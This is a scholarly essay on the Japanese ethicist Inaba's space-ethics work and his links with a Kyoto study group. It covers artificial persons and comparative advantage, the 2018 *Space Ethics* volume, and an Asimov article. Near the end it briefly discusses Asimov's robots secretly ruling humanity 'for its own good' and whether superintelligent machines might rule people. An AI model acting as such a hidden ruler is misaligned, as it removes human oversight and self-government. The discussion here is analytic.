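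Inaba argues that if the Copies ran at least as fast as humans, they could support themselves by processing information, operating robots in dangerous places, or playing characters in virtual theme parks for human visitors. Humans and physical robots would maintain the computers in return, so each side would depend on the other. He worries about what will happen when artificial persons outnumber and outperform natural persons. He accepts that natural persons would still have a comparative advantage in something, but asks what it could be.

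A made-up example shows how the principle works and how little it promises. Suppose there are only two kinds of work, writing reports and teaching lessons:

| | Reports in a day | Lessons in a day | Reports given up to teach one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial person | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Natural person | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The artificial person is better at both teaching and writing reports, but the natural person gives up fewer reports to teach a lesson. Both therefore gain if they trade at, say, three reports a lesson. The natural person teaches two lessons and receives six reports, instead of the two she could have written that day. The artificial person gives up six reports for the two lessons, instead of the ten it would have given up to teach them itself.

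Both gain from trading only because the natural person is further behind at one task than at the other. If the artificial person could also teach 20 lessons a day, each of them would give up one report for every lesson taught, and neither would gain.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living either. In the original example, nobody would pay more than five reports for a lesson, because an artificial person could teach it for that price. The natural person can therefore earn at most ten reports a day. If artificial persons needed so much land and energy that a day's food and housing cost twelve reports, she could not live on her wages, even though teaching was still her comparative advantage.

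Inaba does not answer his question. Some customers might always prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician, but his theme parks suggest that artificial persons could compete even in keeping people company. Natural persons might also live on what they own, as Egan's Copies do, but they would then depend on artificial persons to keep respecting their property.

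## The 2018 book and what the group changed in Inaba's thinking

Inaba had published nearly all of these arguments by 2016, two years before the group's own book. Showado published 宇宙倫理学 (*Space Ethics*), edited by Iseda, Kanzaki and Kureha, in December 2018. Kyoto University's English records list it as Iseda (2018), *Cosmic Ethics*, and also include it among Mizutani's publications.

### The Showado volume

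The book was the main product of Kanzaki's research project. KAKEN's *Research for establishment of space ethics* lists eleven co-investigators, including Inaba and Ohba. In his final report on the grant, Kanzaki says that the team organized the ethical problems raised by human expansion into space and published the book as an overview of the whole debate. He hoped it would give the public, in Japan and abroad, a basis for arguing about space development.

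In the 2015 report, Iseda and Kureha had set two aims for the collection. The first was to help with practical decisions, such as what to do about the space station and whether Japan should concentrate on uncrewed exploration. The second was to renew ethics as a whole by looking from outside at a discipline that had only considered life on Earth. Kanzaki's summary mentions only the practical aim. Inaba's questions about altered humans and robots relate more to the aim of renewing ethics.

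The volume combined full chapters with short lettered columns, and the business ethicist Shunsuke Sugimoto wrote on both near and far problems. According to *Books*, Keio University's list of his publications, he wrote chapter 9, on how space companies should balance profit against their contribution to society, and Column J, three pages on the right to strike in a space colony.

The column's subject had been discussed before the group existed, in a 1988 paper by Fredrick Young that Kanzaki summarised for the 2015 report. Young compared a space colony to a company town. If the employer also controls the ships, workers cannot leave, so he proposed guaranteeing them regular trips home and passage to Earth when they retire. He also asked when a strike would be justified. Young's concern about workers who cannot leave is close to Inaba's worry about forced labour in remote settlements, and his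 remedy would suit Inaba's liberal premises.

The project's reports and his colleagues' publication lists show that Inaba belonged to the team behind the volume, but they don't give the title or argument of anything he wrote for it. The clearest disagreement with him from inside the group that year came from Ohba, whose review of Inaba's 2016 book raised doubts about liberalism in space. Iseda published an essay in 2018 on orbital debris as a problem for environmental ethics, a subject very different from anything Inaba had been discussing.

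### What Inaba already thought before the group met

If the group changed Inaba's mind, his later writing should contain ideas that he could have picked up there and had not expressed before. Most of his main ideas do not meet this standard. For example, he had written about limited-term ownership of robots and the link between space, robots and enhancement before the group met. He also gave a trial lesson on the future of robot ethics at Toko Gakuen, a school, in November 2013. In the Kochi lecture, seven weeks before the group's first meeting, he was still referring interested students to the 2014 paper.

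He did owe something to the Kyoto scholars, though the debt is older than the study group. In the 2014 paper he says that Arnould's was the only substantial book surveying the field. He could point to only two clear outlines in Japanese, both sets of presentation materials. One came from Mizutani and Iseda's talk in February 2013, and the other was a survey of space environmental ethics that Kanzaki had handed out to the Kyoto bioethics circle that June, three months before Inaba first spoke there.

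Inaba credits the Kyoto talks with the idea that space ethics is a kind of applied ethics, whose problems resemble those of bioethics and environmental ethics. He had written about imagined societies and robots for years as a critic of science fiction, and this idea let him organise those interests and present the same material as research in a new field. He might have reached this view from Arnould's book alone, but the talks are the best-documented influence on him.

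### The first text after the meetings

The 2015 report appeared after the study group's first two meetings, so it is the earliest of these texts that the group's discussions could have influenced. Inaba's part is mostly a shorter version of the 2014 argument, with two differences.

One change in Inaba's thinking concerns comparative advantage. In 2014 he had asked what natural persons could still offer once artificial persons had found a place in the economy. In 2015 he asked instead whether artificial persons would find a place there at all. He probably did not need the group for this, since he did his graduate work in economics at the University of Tokyo and the specialisms the group named for its members did not include economics.

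The other difference is about cultural diversity. In 2014 Inaba saw no special problem in distant settlers' culture drifting away from Earth's, because cultures have always diverged. In 2015 he added that people often fear globalisation is making all societies alike, and that asteroid colonies would make cultures more varied again.

Isobe's "grotesque hope" of 2014 was based on much the same idea. But he also warned that looking at the Earth from space can blur the differences between its societies.

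Of all Inaba's ideas, this one is the most likely to have come from the group. Isobe's text came first, and both men were writing for the same publication. But Inaba does not cite Isobe on this point, and he describes the fear of uniformity as common, so he could have encountered it almost anywhere.

### What the group took from Inaba

There is better evidence that Inaba influenced the group. Mizutani cites the 2014 paper as pioneering work. Iseda and Kureha also put changes in human beings, which they call "transhumanity", first on their list of far problems. In describing the group's members, Kureha mentions a social ethicist interested in that subject, evidently Inaba.

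Inaba may also have helped to shape the division between near and far problems. In 2014 he had placed his own topic between short-term practical questions and long-term questions of principle. The 2015 plan keeps those two categories but drops the middle one, which puts altered settlers in the same category as alien minds. This is weaker evidence than Mizutani's citation, since anyone sorting such a mixed set of problems might have divided them by how soon they would arise.

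The group took up Inaba's ideas about enhancement, for which Mizutani credits him, but not his ideas about robots, although he regarded the two as nearly the same moral problem. Mizutani does not credit him on robots, and they are absent from the list of far problems and the later Kyoto lectures.

After 2018 the group's research moved further towards near-term problems. In the final report on his project, Kureha lists crewed Moon missions, debris, technology with both civilian and military uses, space resources and private space travel. The project received 19.8 million yen in direct funding, about eight times as much as the one behind the 2018 volume, and led to a book for general readers in 2022, 宇宙開発をみんなで議論しよう ("Let's All Discuss Space Development"). Inaba took part in this project too, but his next long article moved towards more distant problems.

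### The 2023 article on Asimov

Inaba finished the first draft of the Asimov article in January 2019, the month after the Showado volume appeared, and the final version in October 2022. He remarks in the article that space ethics now mostly deals with the coming decades, or at most the coming millennia, and hardly considers the remote future in which the Earth is ruined and nobody can say for certain who counts as human.

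Much of the article reworks the opening of the 2014 paper. It uses the same examples in a different order, including the virtual-reality episodes of *Star Trek*, Arthur Conan Doyle's spiritualism and Egan's *Diaspora*. It adds an explanation of why aliens have become rarer in serious science fiction. Astronomers have found no sign of them, and writers no longer need them to represent something strange, because the descendants of humans who settle space would be strange enough.

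The new part is a reading of Asimov's later novels, in which humanity has three possible futures. Long-lived "spacers" could colonise the galaxy with the help of robots, or short-lived "settlers" could do it without them. People could also follow the example of Solaria, a planet whose few inhabitants lead stable, perfectly controlled lives and have no wish to expand. The settlers win, and Inaba observes that Asimov dismisses Solaria with almost no argument.

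Asimov could have defended the larger civilisation with psychohistory, his fictional mathematics for predicting history, which works only on huge populations. Inaba doubts that psychohistory would need a quadrillion people, and adds that the rulers of a society of ten thousand could manage without statistics because they could deal with each person individually. He finds a better defence in the diversity of a large, scattered population, which he now treats as a reason for going into space.

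*Foundation and Earth* (1986) ends with a choice that puts this value at risk. Its hero, Trevize, must decide whether all human minds should merge into a single intelligence called Galaxia, as the people of the planet Gaia already have. He decides they should, because a divided humanity might lose a struggle with intelligent beings from other galaxies.

Inaba constructs a utilitarian defence of the merger. He borrows Derek Parfit's view that a person is a collection of pieces of consciousness, not an indivisible unit. If so, a merger could preserve everyone's experiences and need not amount to killing anyone. But Inaba thinks a utilitarian should still reject it, because diversity is useful even to someone who does not value it for its own sake. A utilitarian should also care about the welfare of the aliens, whom Trevize considers only as rivals.

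Inaba then points out that signals travelling at the speed of light would take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no single mind could span it. A planet might merge into one mind, but it would then differ little from Solaria. A civilisation spread over many stars could only be a loose network of largely independent communities. Inaba concludes that in the real universe the three futures reduce to two, a tightly integrated planet or a scattered network.

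Inaba now sees distance from Earth differently. In 2014 he considered the loss of live contact with Earth the main drawback of an asteroid colony, although he allowed that some settlers might welcome it. In 2023 he suggests they might welcome it because an integrated society could turn totalitarian, perhaps with good intentions, and destroy individuality and cultural variety. People who took this risk seriously might move to space to escape it. He remains sceptical about large-scale settlement because he thinks settlers would give up too much convenience.

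This new motive fits poorly with his earlier premise of a liberal order, since a totalitarian government could refuse to let anyone leave. The settlers would have to go while they were still free, and pay heavily to avoid a danger that most of their neighbours did not expect. They might not find freedom when they arrived, either. A fragile habitat needs strict rules, as Ohba had pointed out, and a colony too far from Earth to be controlled is also too far to be helped if its own leaders become tyrants.

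Ohba's review appeared in 2018, and within about a year Inaba was drafting an article suggesting that the liberal order might fail. Ohba could therefore have influenced him, but Ohba doubted that liberalism would work in space, whereas Inaba feared for it on Earth. Inaba also had a closer source in Asimov, whose robots tend to become benevolent dictators and later govern humanity in secret for its own good.

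The article's bibliography gives little support to the idea that the group caused the change. It lists no work by Isobe, Ohba, Iseda or Kureha and omits the 2018 volume. Inaba's own book is the only Japanese study of space ethics it includes. He cites several Japanese novels and a Japanese magazine series on Asimov, so language does not explain the omissions. The subject may explain them, since most of the article is about fiction.

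Inaba's use of Milligan's *Nobody Owns the Moon* may reflect the meetings, since the group read the book in July 2015. He cites it as an example of work that stays within the solar system or close to it. He does not discuss its last chapter, where Milligan suggests that people scattered through space would still need to feel that they shared something and belonged somewhere, even if this was no longer our idea of a common humanity. This raises a good question about Inaba's loose network, because he explains what scattered communities would gain by being different but says little about what they would owe one another.

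On robots, he still holds that a machine with full autonomy would have the standing of a person. He does not return to limited-term ownership or comparative advantage in the article, but he may have had no use for them in an essay on Asimov, so their absence is poor evidence that he had given them up. He adds that machine learning, which Asimov did not foresee, is now producing machines that their makers cannot always predict or understand. He also connects Asimov's hidden rulers with the current debate about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. The 2014 paper ended with the economic threat from more capable machines, and here he also considers whether such machines might rule natural persons.

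### The 2024 dialogues

Shobunsha published Inaba's first collection of dialogues, *宇宙・動物・資本主義* ("Space, Animals, Capitalism"), in May 2024. The 604-page book covers the whole range of his work. Instead of an ordinary preface, Inaba opens with a piece about affirming a pitch-dark future that nobody has entered before.

The first part is about changing ideas of human beings and society. Inaba talks with the legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya about society in the new century, with the writer Hiromitsu Yoshikawa about the future of "the human", and with the sociologist Masahiko Kishi about where sociology is heading. None of the three belonged to the study group in 2015. Their subjects overlap with Inaba's questions about altered humans, but the conversations may come from different years, so the book's publication date does not show when he held a particular view.

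The author's note in the book lists Inaba's works, starting with two on AI, one about capitalism and one about labour. Inaba had first asked, in connection with deep space, whether anyone would have work for an artificial person. In these two books he took up AI and work as subjects in their own right.
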